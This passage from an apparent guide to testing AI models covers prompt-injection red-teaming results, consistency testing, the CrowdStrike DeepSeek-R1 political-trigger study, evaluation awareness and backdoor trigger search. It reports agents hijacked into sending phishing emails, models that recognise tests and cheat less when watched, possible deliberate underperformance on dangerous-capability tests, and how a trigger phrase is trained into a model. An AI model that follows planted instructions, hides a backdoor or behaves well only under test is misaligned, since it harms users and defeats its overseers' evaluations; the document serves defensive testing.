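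Checks outside the model may be more reliable. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine set-ups in which a model had to keep secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that did not fail was ordinary program code that checked each response before delivery, which let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This approach suits a known secret, such as a password, but it is harder to write a rule that recognises all harmful advice.

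### What repeated attempts do to the risk

An attacker who fails can often try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each malicious email has an independent 2% chance of succeeding, an attacker who sends 50 has a 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, chance of succeeding at least once. A success rate that looks acceptable for a single email may therefore be far too high for an agent that anyone can email repeatedly.

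Attempts are rarely independent, however, because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an attack has a 4% chance per attempt on half of an agent's tasks and no chance on the rest. The average is still 2%, but after 50 attempts the attack will have succeeded on only about 44% of the tasks. CAISI saw the same effect when it tried attacks on five tasks 25 times each. The average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, whereas independent attempts with a 57% chance each would have raised it to almost 100%.

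An attacker who finds an input that works can use it again, so the risk after the first success is far higher than the average success rate. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analysed a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running 13 models. Between 0.5% and 1.3% of attempts on the three Claude models succeeded. When the researchers later repeated successful attacks on the same models, at least half worked again.

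The average is also a poor measure of how many different harmful behaviours an attacker can cause. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate in the competition, at 0.5%, but participants still caused 13 of the 37 harmful behaviours they attempted. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, at 8.5%, and participants caused all 37.

In most of the competition's scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent performed the harmful action and its final answer hid this from the user. An organisation worried about the action itself should look at how often it was performed, which was roughly 1–3% of cases for the most robust models. However, participants could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to cause, advantages that real attackers often lack. Most of the models also ran with extended reasoning switched off. The results apply to models from 2025,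 and newer versions can differ a great deal. When the researchers replayed a selection of successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

The replay also showed that attacks that defeat a robust model are the most useful to a tester. Those that had defeated Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time on the other models, while none of the selected attacks that had defeated Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. Resisting attacks developed on a weak model is therefore little evidence that a candidate is robust. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* points out that general ability is not a reliable sign of robustness either.

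### The procedure

1. State the attacker's goal, access and number of attempts. For the bank, the goal might be to make the model forward a statement. The attacker can send emails but cannot see the model's settings, and might manage 50 attempts before someone notices. If the weights are public, assume that the attacker has studied them. Give priority to the failures that would do harm: a model that only sorts emails has little use for refusals, but one that answers customers may need them.

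2. Test ordinary disturbances. Add typing errors, missing words and scanning mistakes to text, or noise, blur and poor lighting to images, at several levels of severity. Record accuracy at each level. Nobody needs to be attacking the model for these to cause failures.

3. Run standard attack suites. They are cheap and make results comparable. A candidate that fails against published attacks needs no further testing to show that it is vulnerable, while one that passes should go on to the next step.

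4. Adapt the attacks to the candidate and to every defence that will surround it. Let software revise them after each attempt, and have people try too. Include conversations of several turns and vague user requests. Develop the attacks on one set of tasks and measure them on another, so that the result does not depend on attacks tailored to the test cases.

5. Run a known model beside the candidate, with the same tools, instructions and number of attempts. If a model with known weaknesses also resists everything, the test itself is probably faulty.

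6. Check the scoring by hand. Many tests use another model to judge whether an attack succeeded, and Nasr and colleagues warn that an attack can fool the judge as well. Read samples of both the successes and the failures.

7. Report success by attempt budget, meaning the share of the attacker's goals achieved within a given number of attempts. The bank's report might state that attackers achieved 1 of 40 goals within one attempt, 5 within ten and 12 within fifty. List the goals separately too, because forwarding a customer's statement is much worse than putting an email in the wrong folder.

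The last step counts what happened over repeated attempts, so it does not need to assume that the attempts are independent. Because it stops at 50 attempts, it does not show what an attacker could do with more.

### The US evaluations of open-weight models

CAISI's tests are among the most detailed public examples of an outside body examining AI models. In September 2025, CAISI published its evaluation of three earlier DeepSeek models: R1, R1-0528 and V3.1. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks covering ability, security and political censorship.

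In the hijacking tests, agents encountered malicious instructions in a simulated environment. Agents running R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow them as agents running the US frontier models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details. A ratio like this should be reported with the underlying rates, since 12% against 1% and 96% against 8% give the same ratio. CAISI does give the rates for jailbreaks. When a common jailbreaking technique was used, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

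Some later evaluations did not cover these risks. In December 2025, CAISI published ability and censorship results for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, but no hijacking rates. The comparisons published for DeepSeek V4 in May 2026 covered ability and cost.

The July 2026 evaluation of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, tested hijacking again, using both fixed and adaptive attacks. Before the final test, CAISI used a separate set of cases to choose the best of 31 public attacks for each combination of model, malicious task and route (an email, a calendar event or a document). None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. Software then developed attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more of these attempts than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed US ones. A tester who stopped after the public attacks would have reported a success rate of zero and missed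 the difference from the US models.

GLM-5.2's refusals were less consistent. It turned down most openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, even with a public jailbreak, but it never refused during ten longer tasks in which it worked as an agent to develop exploits for software flaws. This is a reason to test refusals in the way people will use the model, as well as with single questions.

Later that month, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that another Moonshot model's safeguards also failed to stop it from attempting to develop exploits. That assessment did not measure hijacking.

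One objection to CAISI's work is that it may not be independent. The US government's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and the Commerce Secretary presented the first DeepSeek results as proof that "American AI dominates". The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda. It notes that an independent index showed a fairly steady gap in ability between US and Chinese models, while CAISI's V4 evaluation showed a widening one. This disagreement about ability does not contradict the hijacking results.

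In its security tests of GLM-5.2, CAISI ran the US models with their suppliers' extra safeguards, such as filters around the model, and ran the Chinese models without any. This is a fair comparison of what a user would get from a US supplier's service and from a plain download. But it cannot show how much of the difference comes from the models themselves, or how GLM-5.2 would perform behind filters that its user had added.

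The adaptive test also covered only one malicious task and one route, with five independent runs, so GLM-5.2's ranking could change on other tasks. CAISI keeps the hijacking benchmark private, which makes it harder for developers to train on the test but prevents outsiders from checking the cases. An organisation considering GLM-5.2 could use the results to decide whether to examine it further, then run its own adaptive attacks with the tools and filters it intends to use.

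## Testing whether behaviour stays the same when it should

An organisation may have too few test cases with known correct answers to measure a model's accuracy. It can still test behavioural consistency, meaning whether the model's answers stay equivalent after irrelevant changes. The tester compares the answers with one another, so the correct answer doesn't need to be known.

### Testing a relation between answers

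The tester takes an input, changes it in one known respect and decides in advance how the two answers should relate. Three relations are common:

- The answer should not change. Replacing "Maria" with "Ahmed" in a complaint to the bank should not change which department receives it.
- The answer should change in a known direction. If a clinic's model estimates the risk of heart disease, adding heavy smoking to an otherwise identical record should raise the estimate.
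- Answers reached by different routes should agree. A model that answers questions about the bank's fees should give the same fee in English and Portuguese, and for two phrasings of the same question.

Each relation has the form:

*R*ᵢ(*x*₁, *x*₂) ⇒ *R*ₒ(*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂))

Here *f* is the model, *x*₁ is the original input and *x*₂ is the changed one. *R*ᵢ is the relation between the inputs, for example that *x*₂ is a paraphrase of *x*₁. *R*ₒ is the relation that should then hold between the outputs, for example that they are equal. The model fails the test if *R*ᵢ holds and *R*ₒ does not.

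This method is called metamorphic testing. Terragni's *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) traces it to a 1998 report by Chen, Cheung and Yiu, who wanted to test programs whose correct output is hard to establish. In 2020, Ribeiro and colleagues applied the idea to language software in a testing method called CheckList. Its invariance tests correspond to the first relation above, and its directional tests to the second.

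The largest study on language models is *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* by Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025). They collected 191 relations from 44 earlier papers and used 36 of them to run about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. The models failed 18% of the tests on average. In one failure, GPT-4 had to decide whether one sentence followed from another. It answered that there was no clear connection, but when the researchers paraphrased the input, it answered that the sentence did follow. Newer models may fail less often.

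Some failures are false alarms, because a paraphrase can accidentally change the meaning or because two different answers can both be acceptable. When Cho and colleagues checked 937 failures by hand, about 60% were real errors. *LLMORPH* (2026) reports that the share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and the task, so it is worth checking a sample of failures for each relation before relying on its failure rate. Tests with labelled answers found more faults overall, but missed some that the metamorphic tests caught.

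A model can also be consistent and wrong. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) used a ten-question test about Taiwan's sovereignty, on which DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 Max scored zero in both Chinese and English. Only comparing each model's scores between the two languages would have shown no problem.

*Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) describes a model that was both inconsistent and inaccurate. The researchers asked Llama 4 whether samples of C and C++ code were vulnerable. With neutral wording, it flagged 91% of the vulnerable samples. When they framed the question positively, it flagged only 54% of the same samples. But with neutral wording, it also flagged 91% of the safe samples, so its answers were nearly useless even before the wording changed.

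### How much answers vary by chance

A language model can give different answers to the same input. It calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software normally uses those probabilities to pick one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. At zero, it always picks the most likely one.

A hosted model can give different answers to the same prompt even at a temperature of zero. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) gives three reasons. Graphics processors can add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. The host may send requests to different kinds of hardware. One changed token early in a long answer can alter everything after it. Measurements in *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) show that rounding hardly affects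 tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and matters most for those between 0.2 and 0.8.

These effects can be large enough to mislead a tester. *PromptResponse* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs, even at settings meant to remove randomness. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for grammar and translation, advises against ranking models on gaps below 0.05 on its grammar scale.

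A steady average can hide changes in individual answers. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), GPT-5 wrote test cases for 43 software requirements in each of three runs. Its success rate was close to 96% each time, but the number of valid test cases changed between runs for 10 of the requirements.

### The procedure

1. Choose the relations from the intended use. Terragni suggests starting with five to ten.

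2. Make pairs of inputs that differ only in the chosen respect, and have a person read a sample. This is harder than it sounds. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran (2026), in *SecDrift*, rewrote nine coding tasks for particular industries and found that the rewriting had changed the inputs the program had to accept in six of them. They therefore added a version that replaced only the terminology. The added text must also be irrelevant to the task. In an example from *A.S.E 2.0* (2026), GPT-5.4 wrote exploitable code in every run with four selections of surrounding code, and secure code in every run with a fifth, which contained a safety check it could copy. That is a useful response to relevant information, so it would not count as inconsistency.

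3. Add a control change that nobody expects to matter. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran used online shops and online education as controls for industries such as energy and nuclear power. If the control has the same effect as the change under test, the cause is probably something they share, such as the length of the prompt.

4. Run each version several times with the same settings. Mix the order, so that a change at the host halfway through affects both versions.

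5. Hide the condition from whoever scores the answers, whether a person or another model. If the change was a name, remove the name from the answers first.

6. Compare the variation between versions with the variation within each version.

7. Repeat the largest differences with fresh runs and new cases, since some of them will be due to chance.

The sixth step takes a short calculation. Suppose the bank's model marks an email as urgent with probability *p*, and with probability *q* after the customer's name changes. Two runs on the original disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and two runs on the changed email with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). The average disagreement within a version is therefore:

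*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)

One run on each version gives different answers with probability:

*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)

Subtracting the first expression from the second leaves (*p* − *q*)², which is zero if the name has no effect. With *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.6, the answers disagree 42% of the time between versions and 33% within them. A tester who ran each version once might blame the name for all 42%, when most of it is randomness.

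To find out whether the name has an effect across many emails, the tester averages the differences measured for each email. The standard error, which measures how much this average would vary between samples of emails, is *s*/√*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the differences and *n* is the number of emails. Suppose changing the name raises the share of runs marked urgent by an average of 4 points over 200 emails, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The standard error is 20/√200, or 1.4 points, so the effect is 2.8 standard errors. For a single comparison, an effect above about 2 standard errors is significant at the usual 5% level.

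### Comparing copies, hosts and versions

The same procedure can compare two forms of a component. The tester keeps the inputs fixed and changes the model's compression, host or version. As a control, the tester compares a component with itself.

A compressed copy of a model can be hard to tell from the original. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) reports trials of three statistical methods on copies stored at 8 and 4 bits per weight. None of the methods could reliably distinguish the 8-bit copies of Gemma and Mistral models from the originals. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) compares 16-bit models with 4-bit copies and finds that detection depends on the model and the questions. The method found no difference between two sets of answers from the same 16-bit model, so random variation in the answers did not explain its detections.

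These studies measure whether the copy's outputs differ from the original's, not whether the copy is worse. To test whether it is worse, the clinic should run the original and the copy on laboratory values just above and just below its safe limits, then count how many classifications change.

A host can also run something other than the model it advertises. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) distinguishes five cases:

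- The host uses the right weights with different software or settings.
- It uses a compressed copy without making this clear.
- Some of its servers run an altered copy, so only some answers are affected.
- It uses a different model under the advertised name.
- It recognises likely audits and sends only those to the right model.

To guard against the last case, a tester can send questions that look like the organisation's normal requests and spread them over time. Detecting occasional substitution takes many questions. In trials of *API-TAIL* (2026) on 26 hosted services running Qwen and Gemma models, false alarms stayed below 7%. When another model answered 10% of the requests, a test of 200 questions detected the substitution 33% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the questions.

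A model's answers may differ between hosts only on certain topics. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' answers to 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China. DeepSeek-R1's answers differed markedly from those of a set of mostly Western models, but the answers from the copy hosted by Amazon Web Services did not. The two copies of R1 were nearly indistinguishable on US political topics, so a tester who asked only about those would have missed the difference.

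The most direct way to test a new version is to replay stored inputs. Hosted models are worth testing this way regularly, because suppliers can change them without notice. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), OpenAI researchers took about 1.3 million real conversations, had newer models rewrite the last reply, and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. When the frequency of one kind changed significantly between versions, the replay correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92% of the time, compared with 54% for standard tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. An organisation can do this on a smaller scale by saving a few hundred of its own inputs with the old version's answers, and rerunning the inputs after each update.

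### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the US security company CrowdStrike describes how it used paired prompts to look for political bias in DeepSeek-R1. The researchers ran the downloaded weights directly so that filters in DeepSeek's app or online service could not affect the results.

The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and varied only the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a user's request. The plain version told the model it was a helpful assistant that generates code. Other versions added a type of organisation, a place or group, or both, such as "for an industrial control system based in Tibet". None of these additions was relevant to the tasks. The researchers ran each task five times with each of the 121 versions, sending the model 30,250 prompts in total. Another language model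 scored each program's security from 1 to 5.

R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases with the plain prompt. When the prompt mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet, it wrote severely flawed code in 27.2% of cases. It refused 45% of requests to write code for the Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, sometimes after planning a full answer in its visible reasoning. The Western models in the test almost always complied.

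CrowdStrike summarised the effect on security as an increase of "up to 50%". This is a relative increase. The share of flawed programs rose from 19% to 27.2%, a 43% increase that CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%. In absolute terms, the rise was 8.2 percentage points, or about eight more flawed programs per hundred.

### Whether the Tibet result could be chance

CrowdStrike does not state how many runs are behind each rate. The design implies 250 per setting (50 tasks, five runs each), and 27.2% is exactly 68 out of 250. If the 19% also comes from 250 runs, the standard error of the gap is:

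√(0.19 × 0.81/250 + 0.272 × 0.728/250) ≈ 0.0375

The gap of 8.2 points is therefore about 2.2 standard errors. That would be significant if this were the only comparison, but 120 settings were compared with the plain prompt. With the Bonferroni correction, a gap must be at least about 3.5 standard errors to be significant. CrowdStrike reports that several settings, including mentions of Tibet, differed significantly from the baseline, but doesn't say which statistical test it used or mention any correction.

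Pairing the results by task could change the conclusion. The calculation above treats the runs as unrelated, although both settings use the same 50 tasks. Suppose all the flaws came from 15 tasks, at a rate of 63% with the plain prompt and 91% with the Tibet prompt. The overall rates would be the same, but the standard error would fall to about 2.0 points and the gap would be 4.2 standard errors. If every task had the same chance of a flaw, pairing would make no difference. The published report has no results by task, so outsiders cannot tell which case is closer to the truth. Even a significant result would apply only to those 50 tasks, since the effect could be weaker on others.

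A tester would need about 410 independent runs per setting to detect a gap of this size in a single comparison, according to the sample-size formula used for subgroups. Correcting for 120 comparisons raises the number to about 1,000. Testing a few settings chosen in advance takes fewer runs.

The choice of baseline also matters. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, a September 2025 account of what appears to be the same research, gives a rate of 22.8% for industrial control systems with no place or group named. The rate for Tibet is only 4.4 points higher, or about 1.1 standard errors if both rates come from 250 runs. The rate for an industrial control system run by the Islamic State was 42.1%, which is 4.7 standard errors above the baseline if each setting had 250 programs. However, R1 refused 61% of requests for the group, and if that left only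 about 98 programs to score, the gap would be about 3.4 standard errors.

Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects that CrowdStrike picked out particularly bad results. He points out that the company gave no rates for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet outside industrial control systems.

The scoring adds more uncertainty. CrowdStrike had one person score 85 of the programs, and the judging model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy. If the judge made the same kinds of mistake in every setting, those mistakes would make a real gap look smaller. But a program written for a Tibetan organisation may mention Tibet, which might change how the judge scores it. CrowdStrike does not report removing such words before scoring.

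### Explanations and attempts to repeat the result

CrowdStrike says it doesn't have enough information to determine the cause, but considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code on purpose. Chinese law requires AI services to respect "core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggests that training for this may have led the model to associate certain names with something negative, which could then have affected its code. This would be emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow topic causes bad behaviour elsewhere. The Islamic State result is compatible with this explanation, because a negative association need not involve China.

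*Conditional misalignment* (2026) shows that training can cause this general kind of misbehaviour. The researchers fine-tuned several models, including DeepSeek-V3.1, on a mixture of insecure code and harmless examples. The models seemed well behaved in a standard test, but gave more misaligned answers when a system prompt mentioned coding. This makes CrowdStrike's explanation plausible, but does not show that anything similar happened to R1.

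CrowdStrike adds that R1 will not write insecure code every time these words appear, and that other models may have similar biases. It advises organisations to test a coding assistant in the environment where they will use it, because general benchmarks are not enough.

An attempt to replicate the result failed. *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code* (gersonkroiz) describes four approaches, including a repeat of the original method with two political triggers and a control. Neither trigger made a noticeable difference. Tests of general coding ability and a separate set of 282 security tasks, scored by fixed rules instead of a language model, also showed no effect.

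This is weak evidence against CrowdStrike's finding. The repeat ran 20 tasks five times each, and 100 runs per setting give only about a 28% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2%. The scoring also flagged 85% of the code even without a trigger, which left little room for an increase. gersonkroiz notes that CrowdStrike had left out many details of the experiment and that the team repeating it had no security background.

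Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran tested seven models, including R1, in 2026 and found no significant effect when prompts mentioned industries such as energy, defence or healthcare. They did not test political topics, so their result does not contradict CrowdStrike's. They flagged only 1.8% of R1's programs, and R1 produced code for only 43% of prompts. The measured rate of flawed code from R1 ranges from 1.8% to 85% across the three studies, depending on the tasks and scoring. A difference between settings is meaningful only if both use the same tasks and scoring.

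The fixed rules that Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran used also missed real flaws. When they checked 90 programs from categories where the rules had found nothing, 24 were vulnerable.

An organisation that wants R1 to write code could repeat the comparison with its own name, location and typical tasks. It would learn more from this than from the published figure for Tibet, and would need only a few settings. The comparison might not find triggers that nobody has thought of, which require a different kind of search.

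### Models that recognise a test

A consistency test is reliable only if the model treats the test like ordinary use. Many models can tell the two apart, an ability known as evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 records, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing. In each of the three closed model families, the newest model did best. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found the same ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

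A model that can recognise a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested, or may not act on that awareness. One way to measure how such awareness affects behaviour is to add a line about testing to an otherwise identical prompt. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this in an environment built to tempt agents into cheating. The added line reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% of runs to 7%, but the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the result very tentative, and it comes from a single environment.

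Other evidence suggests that the effect of test awareness is often small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues, who found little change in behaviour when reasoning models said they were being tested. For some models the effect is unknown. Anthropic judged that awareness of a test had shaped a choice in 43% of its audit records for Claude Mythos 5.2. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour.

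Models can behave worse in tests than in real use. In November 2026, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI compared how six models behaved in a test of whether agents respect warnings and in similar situations from real use. The models did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Their behaviour seemed to depend on what they thought the test was measuring. Models that correctly guessed its purpose respected the warning 61% of the time, compared with 23% for those that thought they had to resist malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that the real situations matched the test only approximately.

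The test was still useful for comparing models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that models with better scores also tended to do better in real use. A model can also underperform on purpose. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic considers this possible in tests of dangerous abilities, where a low score could make a model look safer than it is.

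Testers try to measure these effects by comparing test-like settings with realistic ones. The UK AI Security Institute collected tasks from its own staff's use of a coding agent and reran them in its testing software. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) explains that this separates clues in the task from clues in the surrounding software. If a model mistakes a genuine task for a test only when it runs in the testing software, the clue comes from the software.

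Replaying conversations, as OpenAI does, is another realistic way to test a model. GPT-5.2 recognised standard safety tests as tests 98.9–100% of the time, but in replayed conversations all three of OpenAI's measures of test awareness were no more than 2.6 times their level in real use. Convincing replays are harder to make for agents, because simulated tools can return inconsistent results that reveal the test.

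If a model behaves the same way in an obvious test and a realistic one, that is weak evidence when it can tell both from real use. Suppose a model either always behaves well or behaves well only when it recognises a test, and the tester considers these equally likely. It then behaves well in both settings. A model that always behaves well would certainly produce this result. A model that behaves well only under test would produce it whenever it also recognised the realistic version. If that happens with probability *r*, the chance that the model always behaves well is now:

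1 / (1 + *r*)

The chance rises from 50% to only 53% if *r* is 0.9, but to 91% if *r* is 0.1. Adding more tests helps little if the same clue reveals that they are all tests.

The tester therefore needs an estimate of *r*. Counting how often the model mentions in its reasoning that it is being tested gives only a lower limit, since it can recognise a test without mentioning it. Asking the model directly, as Li and colleagues did, is more thorough, but the result depends on the question, and questions chosen for one model can perform near chance on another.

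*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes narrowing claims about a model to match the evidence. For example, a tester could write that the model followed no malicious instructions in 300 simulated tasks, most of which it recognised as tests, instead of writing that it resists malicious instructions.

An organisation can also run the candidate on its real work before relying on it. The bank could have the model sort incoming emails for a month while staff sort them as usual, then compare the results. These emails contain no artificial clues that the model is being tested, but a model that can send messages or change records would still need restrictions, which it might notice. A month of ordinary emails may also contain few situations in which the model could do serious harm.

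## Searching for hidden triggers by running the model

A consistency test reveals a backdoor only if the changes the tester tries include the trigger, so finding an unknown trigger takes a much wider search.

### Why guessing fails

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a simple example. An attacker fine-tunes a small language model to name capital cities correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In some training examples, the attacker puts the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and trains the model to agree with the user. The finished model still answers about 88% of ordinary questions correctly, but it accepts nearly every wrong suggestion when the phrase is present. A tester who didn't use the phrase could ask about every capital without discovering this.

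Trying every phrase is not practical either. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the number of possible phrases is 100,000 multiplied by itself once for each further token:

| Length of phrase | Possible phrases | Time needed at 1,000 phrases a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 100,000 | under 2 minutes |
| 2 tokens | 10 billion | 116 days |
| 3 tokens | 10¹⁵ | about 32,000 years |
| 5 tokens | 10²⁵ | over 300 trillion years |

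A million random three-token phrases would have a one-in-a-billion chance of including a particular trigger. Most possible phrases are nonsense that an attacker might avoid, but there are still far too many sensible ones to test.

The phrase may also have to be in the right place in the prompt. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) planted three kinds of backdoor in two models and tested the triggers at different positions in 50 harmful requests. They conclude that position makes little difference, and most of their results support this, but one backdoor in Llama 2 succeeded on 66% of the requests with the trigger at the start and only 18% with it at the end.

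A tester who can only send inputs and read outputs can search for backdoors by feeding each of the model's answers back to it as the next input. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports that, across six backdoored models, this method activated a backdoor in 19.2% of the combinations of model and starting prompt, compared with 0.8% for repeating the same prompt. However, only some of the 11 types of backdoor in the training data ever appeared.

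### Trigger inversion in image classifiers

Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that forces a model to produce a given output. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced an influential version for image classifiers. For each class, it finds the smallest pattern that makes the model assign many different images to that class, then looks for a class whose pattern is unusually small. Making a model label pictures of many different things "stop sign" normally takes large changes to the pictures, but if an attacker has trained it to call anything with a small white square a stop sign, adding the square is enough.

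A pattern consists of colours *Δ* and a mask *m*, which gives each pixel a value from 0 (keep the original) to 1 (replace it completely). Adding the pattern to an image *x* gives:

*x*′ = (1 − *m*) × *x* + *m* × *Δ*

For each class *y*, the software then solves:

minimise *L*(*f*(*x*′), *y*) + *λ*|*m*| over *m* and *Δ*, for a set of clean images *x*

The loss *L* is small when the model *f* assigns the altered image to class *y*. The pattern's size, |*m*|, is the sum of the mask values, and *λ* sets how strongly the search favours small patterns. Wang and colleagues adjusted *λ* during the search so that the pattern still worked on more than 99% of the clean images.

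To decide which sizes are unusual, they used the median absolute deviation, or MAD. This is the median distance of the sizes from their own median. The anomaly index of a class is:

index = |size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant makes the index comparable to a number of standard deviations when the sizes are normally distributed. The method flags a class if its index is above 2 and its pattern is smaller than the median. Suppose nine classes need patterns of 30, 85, 90, 95, 100, 105, 110, 115 and 120 pixels. The median is 100 and the MAD is 10, so the class with the 30-pixel pattern has an index of 70/14.8, or 4.7. No other class has an index above 1.4.

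Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models that recognised digits, traffic signs or faces. All six had an index above 3, while their clean counterparts were below 2. The method also wrongly flagged 23 classes in one face model and one in another. The patterns it found did not always resemble the planted triggers. In one face model, the pattern was less than a third the size of the planted trigger. Even so, every pattern worked as a trigger, with a success rate above 97.5%.

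The search took 14.6 seconds per class on a face recognition model with 1,283 classes, or 5.2 hours in total. Stopping early on unpromising classes reduced this to 1.3 hours.

The method relies on the trigger being small and most classes being clean. The outlier rule also needs enough classes to compare. If a model has only two, such as urgent and not urgent for emails, both trigger sizes are equally far from their median. The index is then always 0.67 (1/1.4826), so the rule can't flag even an obvious backdoor.

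### Why this is harder with free text

A language model that writes free text has no short list of classes for the tester to go through. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, even a ten-token answer has 10⁵⁰ possible forms, and the tester does not know which one the attacker chose. The bank's email model is easier to test in this respect because it has only a few labels, and the tester could search for text that forces each one.

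Searching for triggers is also harder in text than in images, because words, unlike pixels, cannot change by tiny amounts. A short string that forces bad behaviour is weaker evidence of tampering than a small image patch that does so, because clean language models can also be jailbroken.

### Microsoft's scanner

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that Microsoft researchers published in February 2026. It avoids searching the whole vocabulary by getting the model to repeat parts of its training data. Language models memorise some of what they train on, and the researchers found that backdoored models often reproduce poisoned examples more closely than clean ones. The scanner has four steps:

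1. Extract memorised text. The scanner gives the model the markers that normally come before a user's message, but no message. The model continues with text that may resemble its training examples. The scanner does this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token.

2. Isolate suspicious strings. Software removes duplicates and standard text, then groups similar outputs. It looks for short sequences of characters that occur in at least a third of a group's outputs, joins those that overlap, and keeps the strings from the largest group.

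3. Score the strings. The scanner cuts them into sequences of two, five and ten tokens, places each sequence before a few test prompts and measures how the model responds internally. It keeps the ten sequences with the lowest scores.

4. Check the behaviour. The scanner adds each of the ten to a set of prompts and compares the answers with the model's normal ones.

The score in the third step has three parts, averaged over the test prompts:

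score = *γ* × attention + *δ* × entropy + *ζ* × divergence

The weights *γ*, *δ* and *ζ* set how much each part counts. Attention determines how much each token draws on the earlier ones. In the backdoored models, a trigger's tokens drew mainly on one another, and the rest of the prompt drew little on them. The attention part is the average attention weight from the prompt's tokens to the candidate, so a real trigger should score low on it.

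Entropy measures how varied the model's possible next tokens are:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ × ln *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability of token *i*. If 1,000 tokens are equally likely, the entropy *H* is about 6.9, and if one token is almost certain, *H* is close to 0. A trigger that forces a fixed answer lowers the entropy sharply. The scanner penalizes candidate triggers that only make the model stop at once or repeat a single token, since these also lower the entropy.

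The last part measures how improbable the model's normal answer becomes once the candidate is in front of the prompt:

divergence = (1 / (*S* × ln *V*)) × Σ ln *p*(*b*ₜ)

The *b*ₜ are the tokens of the normal answer, *S* is the number of those tokens the scanner compares, and *V* is the size of the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000, a candidate that lowers each token's probability from 0.5 to 0.0001 changes this part from −0.06 to −0.80.

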